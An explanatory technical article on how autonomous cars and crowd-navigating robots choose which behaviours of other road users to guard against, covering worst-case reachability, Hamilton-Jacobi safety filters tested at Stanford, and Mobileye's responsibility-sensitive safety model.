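# Reasonable-Behavior Assumptions and Worst-Case Reachability in Autonomous Driving

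## Why a car cannot guard against everything others might do

An automated car's sensors and software estimate where everything nearby is and how fast it is moving. A planner then picks a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and a controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats with fresh measurements a fraction of a second later. Planning safely is difficult because the outcome depends on what other people do while the car carries out its plan, and nobody knows that in advance.

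The ego vehicle is the automated car whose decisions are under discussion. Every other driver, cyclist, pedestrian or automated car in traffic is a road user. The ego vehicle's designer has to decide which actions by other road users its plan must survive without a crash. These actions form the adversary set. A small set might contain only the car ahead keeping its speed. A larger one would add the car ahead braking as hard as its tires allow. The largest contains every physically possible motion, including a deliberate swerve into the ego vehicle's door. A safety model turns the designer's choice into a rule that specifies which traffic situations count as unsafe and what the ego vehicle may do in them.

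The largest adversary set is attractive because a plan that is safe against anything others might do needs no guess about their intentions. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, sort earlier prediction methods by how many futures they cover. A method that predicts one future for each neighbor, or a finite sample of futures, leaves infinitely many unexamined. Probability distributions cover more, but a computed collision probability of zero does not generally prove that a collision is impossible. To prove that, the analysis has to enclose every future the adversary set allows. When the set includes everything physically possible, the analysis is called worst-case reachability, and no car on a busy road can pass it if it is applied literally.

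### The boxed-in car

The standard illustration comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, a company that builds driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. They then describe a car in the middle of a multi-lane highway, surrounded by other cars. If the driver on the left steers right, the central car cannot move away, because there is a car on its right. It cannot brake hard without risking a crash with the car behind, and the car ahead keeps it from accelerating away. No action by the central car can rule out a collision, so none is absolutely safe.

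Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors argue that the ego vehicle will inevitably get boxed in on any highway with more than two lanes, and that forbidding this "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Even a car waiting at a red light fails the definition, since the driver coming up behind might not stop.

Human drivers cannot guard against everything others might do either. According to Mobileye, they can still drive because they make "reasonable" assumptions about how badly others will behave, whereas a driver who had to allow for the extreme worst case could not drive at all. The company's safety model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), is based on this idea. A reasonable-behavior assumption is a stated limit of this kind on what others will do.

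Too much caution can bring traffic to a halt even when nobody is trying to cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a driver who takes "being careful" to mean never affecting anyone else's motion. This driver can change lanes only when the gap is large enough that nobody else has to adjust, and in dense traffic such a gap may not appear. Similarly, a car that allows for unlimited braking by the vehicle ahead must treat that vehicle as if it were already standing still.

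### How fast the possibilities spread

The boxed-in car shows that a car cannot, even in principle, guard against everything others might do. How much road the worst case rules out in ordinary driving depends on geometry, and the basic tool for calculating it is the forward reachable set, which contains every state a road user could be in after a given time. A state includes speed and heading as well as position, but positions matter most for collision checks. If the ego vehicle's planned path never overlaps the area a neighbor could occupy at the same moment, the two cannot collide.

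Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, use a simple formula for the area a neighboring vehicle could reach. It assumes only that the vehicle's acceleration in any direction cannot exceed a, the most its tires can supply. After t seconds, the vehicle must be somewhere in a circle of radius ½·a·t², centered on the point it would have reached by going straight at its current speed.

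With an acceleration limit of 4 m/s², well short of an emergency maneuver on dry road, the radius is 2 meters after one second, 8 meters after two and 18 meters after three. A highway lane is about 3.5 meters wide, so after two seconds the neighbor could be more than two lanes to the left or right of where it was heading. Orzechowski and his co-authors use a limit of 10 m/s² in a worked example, which makes the radius 20 meters after two seconds. The area of the circle grows with the fourth power of time, so a planner looking twice as far ahead must keep clear of sixteen times as much ground.

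The circle is a deliberate overestimate, since cars cannot slide sideways, but at highway speed the correction is tiny. A car doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) that turns with a steady sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² follows an arc with a radius of 225 meters and is 7.95 meters off its original line after two seconds.

Two cars side by side in adjacent lanes have perhaps 1.7 meters between them, and the forward reachable set of one closes that gap in about 0.9 seconds. Any plan to stay alongside for longer fails the check, although drivers do it for minutes at a time without incident. Althoff and Magdici accept that the reachable sets grow until they block the road. They therefore verify only a short stretch of the plan and the fail-safe trajectory that follows it, a stored emergency path that brings the ego vehicle to a safe state. For anything further ahead, they rely on ordinary predictions of likely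 behavior.

Part of the excess arises because the calculation leaves out the ego vehicle's ability to respond. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, point out that a plan which avoids the forward reachable set is fixed in advance, even though the ego vehicle will keep watching and can react if the neighbor swerves. They propose using the backward reachable set instead. It is computed backward in time from the collision and contains every state from which a hostile road user could force a crash whatever the ego vehicle does. Outside that set, the ego vehicle can always avoid the crash if it responds in time.

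Suppose both cars can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle responds instantly, and only sideways motion is considered. If the neighbor swerves toward the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle swerves away equally hard and the gap between them stays the same. The backward reachable set therefore requires almost no clearance for a two-second plan, whereas the forward one required 8 meters. But after those two seconds, both cars have moved 8 meters sideways, which is more than two lanes. The ego vehicle cannot escape this way if a wall or a third car is in that space. The boxed-in car would hit one neighbor while swerving away from another.

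The backward reachable set accounts for the ego vehicle's own reactions, which removes a large amount of unnecessary caution. But it leaves the adversary set unchanged. The calculation still assumes that the neighboring vehicle can do anything physically possible and is trying to cause a crash.

### Freezing and overreaction

When the adversary set is too large for the space available, the planner can fail in two ways. It may reject every path forward as unsafe and stop, which is called freezing. Or the only path that passes the check may be a violent one, so the car brakes hard or swerves to avoid a threat that the other road user does not pose, which is called defensive overreaction. A single planner may do both within a minute. Freezing obstructs traffic, while overreaction can cause a crash, for example with the driver behind.

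The clearest study of both failures is of small robots among pedestrians, not cars. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner finds no safe way forward once a crowd becomes complex enough, so the robot stands still even though a feasible path usually exists.

Trautman and Krause concluded that the quality of individual prediction had little to do with the problem, which most researchers at the time blamed on poor prediction. A common method assumed that each person would keep walking at constant velocity, with some random acceleration added, so the region where that person might be grew the further ahead it predicted. If poor prediction were the cause, the fix would be to shrink those regions, either with better models of how individuals walk or by holding the uncertainty at a low fixed value.

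*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, gives the full argument. It scores each possible robot path by its length plus penalties for collisions, so lower scores are better. It then assumes the planner knows exactly where each person will walk. The best path must pass between these known paths on a floor of fixed size. Every additional person takes up more of the floor, so past some density no clear path remains and the lowest achievable score keeps rising. Uncertainty about where people will walk makes each person take up even more floor, so perfect prediction is the most favorable case, and the robot still freezes in it.

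The argument leaves open how dense a crowd must be for this to happen, and Trautman agrees that precise prediction works well enough in a sparse crowd. But a few people walking shoulder to shoulder toward the robot are enough to send it on a long detour, even when they would have let it through.

The "perfect" predictions describe where people would walk if the robot had no effect on them, but people do react. They turn a shoulder or move apart, and they expect others to do the same. Trautman calls this joint collision avoidance and proposes building it into the prediction. The method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over the whole future path of each person and of the robot. It then multiplies these together with a factor for every pair at every moment, 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets the width of the safety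 margin and α sets its strength. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls toward 1 − α as they meet. This makes combinations of paths that include collisions improbable, and those in which everyone adjusts slightly more likely. The planner finds the most probable combination, moves the robot one step along its path in that combination, takes new measurements and repeats.

Trautman rejects the assumption that everyone gives way to the robot, because such a robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, nobody has priority. The robot initially expects cooperation, but as it nears someone who is not yielding, its measurements come to outweigh that expectation and it goes around. This reasonable-behavior assumption is not a guarantee, since the correction may come too late if someone stops cooperating at the last moment.

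Trautman first tried the method on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich, giving the planners the same start and goal as a real person who had walked through the crowd. Over ten runs, the planner without cooperation took paths about 9% longer on average than the cooperative one, usually around the outside. In one run it still passed closer to someone than any of the ten real walkers had. Because the pedestrians were recorded, they could not respond to a robot. The real walker had already opened a gap in the crowd, and the test showed only that the cooperative planner predicted it.

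### The cafeteria experiment

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reported in 2013 on 488 runs of a wheeled robot in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 meters of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, in an area of about 20 square meters. Its top speed was 0.3 m/s, far below walking pace. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, whose only instructions were signs at the doors warning of a robot, and the planner considered the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Early versions were so low and slight that diners didn't notice them, so the team added a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

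The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the operator had to trigger an emergency stop. The operator was supposed to do this when the robot came within a meter of a person and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. The failures are therefore near misses, as judged by a human observer.

| Who or what steered | What it assumed about people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
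| Noncooperative planner | Each person follows a predicted path, whatever the robot does | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative planner, single goal | People and robot make room for each other; each person has one known destination | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative planner, several goals | The same, with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner | People continue as they are for half a second; the robot drives straight ahead as fast as seems safe | 80 | None, by design |
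| Human with remote control | Left to the operator | 85 | None, by design |

Each failure occurred in a different planner. The reactive planner never endangered anyone, but above 0.55 people per square meter it froze, waiting for the crowd to thin before moving forward. The noncooperative planner overreacted. When it found no way through the middle, it crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things. Trautman and colleagues report that it was unsafe in more than half of its runs at densities of 0.3 people per square meter and above. The several-goals planner was unsafe in fewer than 30% of its runs at densities up to 0.65. At densities above 0.8, where people stand nearly shoulder to shoulder, the noncooperative planner and both cooperative planners were unsafe in most of their runs.

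The comparison with the single-goal planner is the most informative. That planner modeled where each individual was going more crudely than the noncooperative planner did, yet it was much safer. This result fits the view that the noncooperative planner needed a model of interaction rather than better predictions of each individual.

The reported ratio of more than three to one probably overstates the cooperative planners' advantage, because they happened to meet thinner crowds. Reweighting the published failure counts at each density to match the crowds that the noncooperative planner met gives unsafe rates of roughly 32% for the cooperative planner with several goals and 42% for the one with a single goal, against the same 63% for the noncooperative planner. The advantage is then nearer to twofold, and the counts at high density are small (the several-goals planner made only five runs at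 densities above 0.8). Trautman, who developed the cooperative method, also walked behind the robot and decided when to stop it. Trautman acknowledges that this presence probably influenced the crowd, and tried to keep it the same for every planner. These problems do not seem enough to overturn the result, but they are reasons not to rely heavily on the exact percentages.

They should certainly not carry over to roads. The cafeteria robot could stop within half a second, and once stopped it was a nuisance but harmless. Roboticists call the corresponding goal passive motion safety, which requires only that the robot be at rest in any collision. Orzechowski and colleagues consider this standard too weak for cars. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs almost four seconds and 56 meters to stop, and it is then a hazard because it is standing in a live traffic lane.

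The structure of the argument does carry over. A planner that treats others as moving obstacles that don't react to it will run out of room in dense traffic, however well it predicts their movements. To merge or cross a busy junction, a car has to count on somebody else slowing down. It then excludes some physically possible behavior from the adversary set, and the safety of the maneuver depends on nobody behaving that way. People can also take advantage of a machine that yields. One diner at Caltech noticed that the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept stepping in front of it.

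There is no agreed way to choose which behaviors to leave out. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts road traffic with shipping and aviation, where universally agreed rules specify how vessels and aircraft must avoid one another. For automated cars, companies, academics and standards bodies have each proposed safety models that rest on different assumptions about other road users. Each proposal must specify which behaviors belong in the adversary set, who has the authority to decide, and what happens when someone acts outside that set.

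## A test car guarded against a hostile driver

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at Stanford University tested a controller on a full-size car. Its adversary set included almost everything another driver could do, so it assumed that the driver alongside might be trying to hit the car. In the tests, people steered carelessly into the car's path. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018) reported the first trials. The longer 2020 paper by Leung and colleagues added a virtual wall at the road's edge, a comparison of how hard each controller braked and swerved, and a simpler competing method.

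### The game between two cars

The analysis treats the two cars as players in a game, in which the ego vehicle tries to avoid a collision and the neighbor tries to cause one. The ego vehicle's input, u, is its steering angle and its drive or brake force. The neighbor's input, d, is how sharply it turns and how hard it accelerates. The state x describes the cars' relative position and how they are moving. The function f(x, u, d) gives the rate at which x changes.

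Let ℓ(x) be the distance between the outlines of the two cars, negative when they overlap. The value function V(x) is the smallest separation the cars reach from state x if both sides play perfectly. Where V is positive, the ego vehicle can avoid contact whatever the neighbor does. The states where V is zero or less make up the backward reachable set.

A simplified case shows what V measures. Suppose only sideways motion matters, the cars are 1.7 meters apart, and the ego vehicle can accelerate sideways 1 m/s² harder than the neighbor. If the gap is closing at w m/s, the cars are closest after w seconds, when the gap has shrunk by w²/2 meters. V is the remaining gap. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, V is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2 meters. At 2 m/s, V is 1.7 − 2 = −0.3 meters, so the neighbor can force a 30-centimeter overlap even though the cars are not yet touching.

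Realistic cars allow no such formula, so a computer works backward from the collision. In a game of zero length, V is simply ℓ. The computer then lengthens the game by one short step at a time. From every state, it finds the u that leads to the best next state when the neighbor answers with the worst d. The new value is the value of that next state or the present separation, whichever is smaller. As the steps shrink, the procedure becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

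∂V/∂t + min{0, max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d)} = 0, with V(0, x) = ℓ(x)

Time t is zero at the end of the game and negative before it, so a three-second game starts at t = −3. The first term, ∂V/∂t, is the rate at which V changes with the starting time. The gradient ∇V gives the rate at which V changes with each component of the state. Multiplying it by f gives the rate at which safety is rising or falling. The ego vehicle maximizes that rate and the neighbor minimizes it. The min{0, …} makes V account for collisions at any time during the game. Without it, V would depend only on the separation at the end, and a car that had collided with its neighbor and then moved clear would count as safe.

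The order of the maximum and the minimum determines which player sees the other's choice before acting. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial on the method, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain that the adversary sees the other player's current choice at each instant, but not its future choices. A real driver doesn't have this advantage, but the analysis assumes it because, whatever the ego vehicle does, one of the neighbor's possible actions will be the worst, and the guarantee has to cover that one.

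The ego vehicle picks a new u at every instant, so the game includes the later reactions that a forward check leaves out. Leung and colleagues also prefer the backward reachable set for a practical reason. A forward check runs only when the planner does, and their planner updated its path about three times a second, too slowly for a sudden swerve. With the backward set, a computer can solve the game in advance and store V in a table, from which the car can read a safe command almost instantly.

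### Swapping lanes on a test track

The Stanford car, X1, weighs almost two metric tons and has electronically controlled steering, throttle and brakes. Its task was a traffic weave, in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short stretch of road, as when one is joining a highway and the other is leaving it. The team scaled the maneuver down from highway speed to an average of about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

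The neighboring car was either virtual or a one-tenth-scale model. In most trials, a person drove the virtual car with a joystick, and X1 received its exact position and speed as data. In the others, a person drove the radio-controlled model, which carried a mast tall enough for X1's laser scanners to detect. Those trials ran at about 4 m/s, close to the fastest the model could go with its mast in a crosswind.

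Seven numbers described the state: the neighbor's relative position (two numbers) and heading, the neighbor's speed, and X1's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The team computed V on a grid of about 10 million points, which took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. The grid was still coarse, with points 2.5 meters apart along the road and 0.8 meters apart across it.

The adversary set only approximated what was physically possible. The team gave the neighbor the same power, steering and friction limits as X1, because a faster or more agile pursuer could eventually catch X1 from almost anywhere and nearly every state would count as unsafe. But to keep the number of state variables small, they also gave the neighbor a simpler model that let it bend its path instantly, which no real car can do.

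The experiment compared three controllers, all following a path from the same planner:

- The tracking controller followed the planned path and contained no safety check of its own.
- The switching controller did the same until V fell to 0.05, then dropped the plan and applied the best avoidance command, the u that maximizes the rate of change of V against the worst d.
- The constrained controller also acted at 0.05, but it kept following the plan as closely as it could, using only commands that would not let V fall.

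In the third case, the permitted commands are the safety-preserving controls, {u : min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0}. Leung and colleagues observed that this set often contains more than the single best avoidance command, so the car may be able to stay safe without abandoning its plan. To solve for a command 100 times a second, the controller approximated the set with linear constraints and allowed violations at a heavy penalty, so that it always had some answer.

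When the virtual car swerved into X1's path, each controller behaved as its design would suggest. The tracking controller did not respond. The switching controller took X1 far outside the lane boundaries, which the researchers say was arguably an overreaction. The constrained controller also braked and swerved, but less.

Over repeated trials, the team scored safety by how far and for how long V went below zero, and efficiency by the car's acceleration. The constrained controller scored close to the switching controller on safety and close to the tracking controller on efficiency. The switching controller was the safest by a small margin, but it achieved this by braking heavily and swerving sharply. The safety score is not an independent check, because it comes from the same value function that two of the three controllers are designed to keep from going below zero, and that function turned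 out to be wrong in important ways.

### Swerving away from a neighbor that stayed in its lane

The constrained controller could also overreact. In some of the faster trials, it took X1 completely outside the lane boundaries in a large, smooth swerve. The defensive overreaction was even clearer in a simulation where the researchers programmed the neighboring car to stay in its lane alongside X1. As soon as the automated system took over, X1 swerved off to the right.

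The cause was the shape of the backward reachable set. When two cars travel in parallel at similar speeds, the set is wide and roughly pear-shaped, because a neighbor that can bend its path instantly can turn into X1 before X1 can get away. A neighbor slightly toward X1's side of its own lane was already inside the set or its safety margin. The controller could not account for the neighbor's normal driving, because V depends only on position and motion and is the same for an attentive driver as for a hostile one in the same state.

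Nothing in the original game kept X1 on the road. In this simulation, it drove completely off the right side, returned quickly to reach the other lane in time, overshot, and went off the left side too. The team then added a virtual wall along the edge of the road and tried two ways of making X1 avoid it.

One way to handle the wall was to solve a second game, with X1 against the wall. X1 then did not react to the wall until the last possible moment, when it braked almost to a standstill and turned the wheel to its limit. The method assumes that the car can and will take extreme action, so it does not intervene until extreme action is needed. The other way was to limit how far X1 could stray sideways at every point of the path it was about to follow. With this limit, X1 steered back smoothly and missed the wall. Leung and colleagues concluded that the game should be used only for things that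 can act unpredictably. A wall's future position is known, so the car can spread its response over the whole path.

They still handled the neighbor and the wall as separate problems, because a joint game would have needed more state dimensions. When both are close, there may be no single command that is safe against each, as in a two-sided version of the boxed-in car.

### Why the safety values went negative

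In theory, a controller that acts while V is positive can keep it positive forever. But V dipped below zero in every trial and simulation, even with the switching controller.

Leung and colleagues attribute this mainly to their model of X1. They computed V as if X1 could set any steering angle immediately, but its steering took about two seconds to move from one limit to the other (the 2018 paper gives about one second). The computation therefore included escapes that the car was too slow to make. The coarse grid may have added further errors.

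A larger safety margin would not have solved the problem. V was about 0.5 when the cars were side by side in their lanes at 8 m/s, and a swerve could lower it to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A threshold above 0.5 might have given the steering time to respond, but the controller would then have pushed X1 out of its lane at the start of every weave, even when the neighboring driver was considerate.

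The table overestimated X1's abilities, and its excessive pessimism about the neighboring driver did not make up for that error. X1 swerved away from a harmless driver and still had no strict guarantee of safety against a hostile one. Assuming a wider range of hostile behavior protects the ego vehicle only if the model of that vehicle's own abilities is accurate.

The obvious fix is to add the steering rate of both cars, which would bring the total to nine dimensions. With nine grid points for each new dimension, the grid would be 81 times as large. If computing time grew in proportion, the computation would take nearly eight months instead of 70 hours.

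### What the worst-case check prevented

These faults have to be weighed against the danger of driving without such a check. Leung and colleagues simulated a simpler controller that predicted, at every step, that the neighbor would hold its current speed and heading. When the neighbor curved into X1's lane, each straight-line prediction slightly overestimated the available room, and by the time the danger was clear, no command could avoid the crash. Against the same neighbor, the constrained controller avoided both the neighbor and the wall.

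On the track, the constrained controller also handled joystick drivers who swerved straight into X1's path, and X1 still completed the lane swap. When the radio-controlled car nudged toward it, X1 moved gently aside, even though it was now relying on its own sensors. The controller did not need to predict what the driver would do, which is an advantage because predictions are likely to be least reliable when a driver is careless. However, the trials involved only one neighboring car at a time and low speeds.

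The researchers accept that absolute safety on a crowded road may be unrealistic. They suggest that when a collision can no longer be ruled out, V should measure how bad it would be. A controller could then choose a slow or glancing impact over a violent one.

### More cars on the road

Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, applied the method to a simulated highway with 100 other vehicles. Their safety filter, a controller that overrides another controller only when necessary, solved a separate game against each neighbor and looked for a command that was safe in all of them. A boxed-in car may have no such command, so the team also changed the planner. In addition to rewarding speed and crash avoidance, the planner now scored each option by the lowest V against any neighbor, which discouraged it from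 getting boxed in.

The table gives their results from 20 30-second runs of each combination. The fifth column is the share of moments when a collision was at least three seconds away, assuming constant speeds.

| Planner | Safety filter | Filter active | Mean acceleration | Collision at least 3 s away | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0% | 0.39 m/s² | 50.2% | 28.1 m/s |
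| Ordinary | Switching | 51.7% | 5.94 m/s² | 99.6% | 21.1 m/s |
| Ordinary | Constrained | 63.2% | 3.47 m/s² | 99.9% | 21.0 m/s |
| Scores V | None | 0% | 0.42 m/s² | 95.6% | 22.6 m/s |
| Scores V | Switching | 9.5% | 1.27 m/s² | 100.0% | 21.9 m/s |
| Scores V | Constrained | 18.1% | 1.15 m/s² | 99.9% | 22.0 m/s |

Changing the planner did more for smoothness than changing the filter. With the ordinary planner, which the team had deliberately encouraged to drive dangerously, the switching filter produced a mean acceleration of almost 6 m/s², comparable to continual hard braking. When the planner took V into account, either filter seldom needed to intervene much, and the car was slightly faster. A filter based on RSS was active in more than half of the samples with the same planner, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this was because the planner and that filter measured safety differently.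 Because the other vehicles all followed standard models of ordinary traffic, the experiment shows how much the precautions interfere with normal driving but provides little evidence of how well they work against a hostile driver.

### Making the filter less intrusive

More recent work has kept the game and changed when and how strongly the filter acts. Stanford picked its threshold of 0.05 by hand. The filter needs this margin because the controller issues commands at intervals, and the car can enter the unsafe set between them. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) computes the margin instead. It adds a second game, lasting one control interval, in which both players push toward danger. Solving this game finds every state from which the car could enter the unsafe set before the next command, and the filter acts only in those states. Borquez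 tested the method on a simulated robot moving at 0.3 m/s with a perfect model of its motion, so the test does not cover errors like those in the model of X1.

The Stanford filter was also abrupt. It did nothing while V was above the threshold, and below the threshold it did not let V fall at all. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ban on any fall in V as a source of excess caution. A control barrier-value function relaxes the ban to dV/dt ≥ −α(V), where α is zero at V = 0 and grows with V. V may then fall quickly when the car has plenty of margin, only slowly when it has little, and not at all at V = 0. This lets the filter begin with small corrections, and it may never need a violent one.

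*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines this softer filter with a planner that also uses V, much as Wang and colleagues did. (*Safety with Agency* (2025), on assisting racing drivers, describes a related approach, filter-aware planning, in which the planner predicts what the filter will do.) The DualShield planner starts from thousands of random command sequences and refines them step by step, penalizing any that enter the unsafe set. In 100 simulated U-turns across oncoming traffic, it completed every turn without a collision, in 4.7 seconds on average. The other drivers yielded, ignored the car or accelerated to contest the right of way. The same type of planner without the value function crashed in 10% of runs. Another method, which used V with a switching filter, never crashed, but it completed only 80% of its turns, took 7.4 seconds and drove more than twice as jerkily.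 That method also used a different planner, so these differences can't be attributed to the filter alone. DualShield needed 0.78 seconds of computing for each planning step, far too long for a car meant to get a new command every 0.1 seconds.

DualShield's adversary set is also much smaller than Stanford's. The ego vehicle can turn at up to 60 degrees per second but its neighbors at only 10, and the game lasts one second. In that time, a neighbor initially driving straight at 2 m/s could move sideways by about 17 centimeters, in quarter-scale lanes 1.5 meters wide. These limits exclude the sudden swerve that the Stanford trials were built around. The hostile drivers in the simulation accelerated but did not swerve, so they stayed within the assumed limits. The method still solves for the worst case, but only among the behaviors that a reasonable-behavior assumption allows.

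*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the steering problem more directly. It describes a filter for a full-size electric car in which the commands are the rates of change of steering and drive force, so the game accounts for how quickly the car can respond. Using a neural network to learn V, instead of computing it on a grid, makes eight vehicle states manageable, but the learned value function carries no formal guarantee. In tests, a professional driver tried to force the car out of a marked corridor at up to 20.8 m/s and close to the limit of tire grip. The filter altered the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car's center of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. The opponent was the car's own driver, together with modeled disturbances, so the trials did not test how the filter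 responds when nearby cars swerve.

The simulations also show that a pessimistic model can't replace a correct one. The true tire friction coefficient was 0.92. When the filter overestimated it by 0.20, the car left the corridor in 43% of runs. Underestimating it by the same amount led to failure in 40% of runs, because the filter's overcautious corrections pushed the car out.

If a car could solve the game again while driving, it could update such assumptions as conditions changed. Weekly and Bayen solve a four-dimensional pursuit game in 16 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, with 31 grid points per dimension (*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, 2026). The Stanford game had seven dimensions and would need about 30,000 times as many grid points at the same resolution, which is still too many for this approach.

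None of these improvements lets the filter distinguish a careless neighbor from an attentive one. For that, it has to narrow the adversary set using driving data (as NVIDIA researchers do), traffic rules (as a Munich group does), or observations of the person in front of the car. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a filter that uses such observations. In the simulated test, a person crossing the road could be either a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 m/s in the crossing direction, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s. The filter guards against both until the probability of one falls below 20%, then drops that one from the game. If it drops the rider, it only has to guard against crossing speeds of up to 2 m/s.

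This benefit depends on the car correctly interpreting what it sees. Hu trained a simulated opponent to exploit the filter, and it learned to move ambiguously, keeping the car's estimate close to fifty-fifty so that the car could not identify it in time. Hu therefore certifies and uses the filter only where the car's inference is likely to be reliable. The resulting statistical guarantee is that, with a chosen level of confidence, the probability of a failure stays below a set limit.

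## Mobileye's responsibility-sensitive safety

Stanford's filter guarded against almost anything the driver alongside could do, and it swerved away from a car that was keeping to its lane. In responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), Mobileye's researchers first set limits on how badly they expect other road users to behave, then worked out what the ego vehicle must do to avoid a crash in the worst case within those limits. If someone exceeds the limits and a crash follows, that person is responsible for it. RSS still computes a worst case, which is why NVIDIA researchers could later treat it as a special case of a game like Stanford's, but it guards against a far smaller set of behaviors.

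### Putting numbers on reasonable care

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their limits on the duty of care, a principle of tort law, which lets people sue for harm others have done them. The duty requires anyone doing something that could hurt others to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends on social norms, and courts work it out one accident at a time. A car's computer must be given the answer in advance, as a distance or a braking rate, so RSS writes one interpretation of the duty of care as formulas.

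Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors argue that test mileage is an impractical way to show that a car is careful enough. They estimate that human driving results in about one fatal accident per million hours, and they expect the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving at 30 miles per hour, and changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again. They also don't trust simulation to fill the gap, because a new way of driving might confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't model.

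Mobileye's researchers set three aims for their interpretation of the law. It should be sound, meaning that it agrees with how people understand the law. As part of this, they wanted to prove that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules, a result they call "utopia". It should be useful, so that the car drives with some agility and does not block traffic. And it should be efficiently verifiable. A rule would be impossible to check if it required the car to foresee what they call a butterfly effect, in which an innocent-looking action leads through a long chain of events to a crash that is the car's fault.

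Five common-sense rules follow from this:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how such maxims are expressed mathematically. For each traffic situation, the designer specifies a condition that the car can check immediately from present positions and speeds, and a proper response, which is the braking or steering the car must carry out when the condition is about to fail. The designer then proves that a car will not collide if it starts the response while the condition still holds. The car can therefore use present measurements to determine whether it can avoid a future collision. Hasuo likens this to a contract in which each road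 user may assume that the others follow the rules and must follow them too.

### The safe following distance

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car in a single lane. In the worst case that RSS allows, the car in front brakes at the assumed maximum rate. The ego vehicle accelerates at its own maximum rate throughout its response time, then brakes at only the minimum rate its designer has promised.

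Call the ego vehicle's speed v_r (for the rear car) and the front car's speed v_f. During the response time ρ, the ego vehicle covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² and its speed rises to v_r + ρ·a_accel. Stopping from that speed takes a further (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·a_min,brake). Meanwhile, the front car stops within v_f²/(2·a_max,brake). The ego vehicle must not travel further than the gap plus the front car's stopping distance, so the smallest safe gap is

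d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·a_min,brake) − v_f²/(2·a_max,brake)}

Of these parameters, only a_max,brake, the hardest braking the ego vehicle has to be ready for, is an assumption about the other driver. The response time, the greatest acceleration a_accel and the least braking a_min,brake describe the ego vehicle, so its designer can test them and build the software to respect them.

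Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The ego vehicle takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. It travels up to 31 meters while responding and up to 128 meters while braking, 159 in all. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 56 meters before stopping, so the required gap is about 103 meters. The table shows how the gap changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. All the values are illustrative.

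| Assumption | Required gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 103 m |
| Front car could brake at 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 159 m |
| Ego vehicle responds in 0.3 s | 70 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 60 m |

The third row gives the worst-case gap, which the reasonable-behavior assumption shortens by 56 meters in the first row. The ego vehicle's guarantees about its own behavior matter just as much. If it is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², the gap falls to 60 meters, which is the familiar two-second rule. However, the ride is then rougher whenever the response is triggered, since Hasuo interprets a_min,brake as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.

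The follower cannot know how hard the front car can brake, so it has to assume a limit, a_max,brake. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors acknowledge a trade-off in choosing it. A higher value makes the model more sound, because fewer real drivers will exceed it, but less useful, because the follower has to keep a longer distance. The researchers want regulators to set such values so that all road users know what they may assume about each other.

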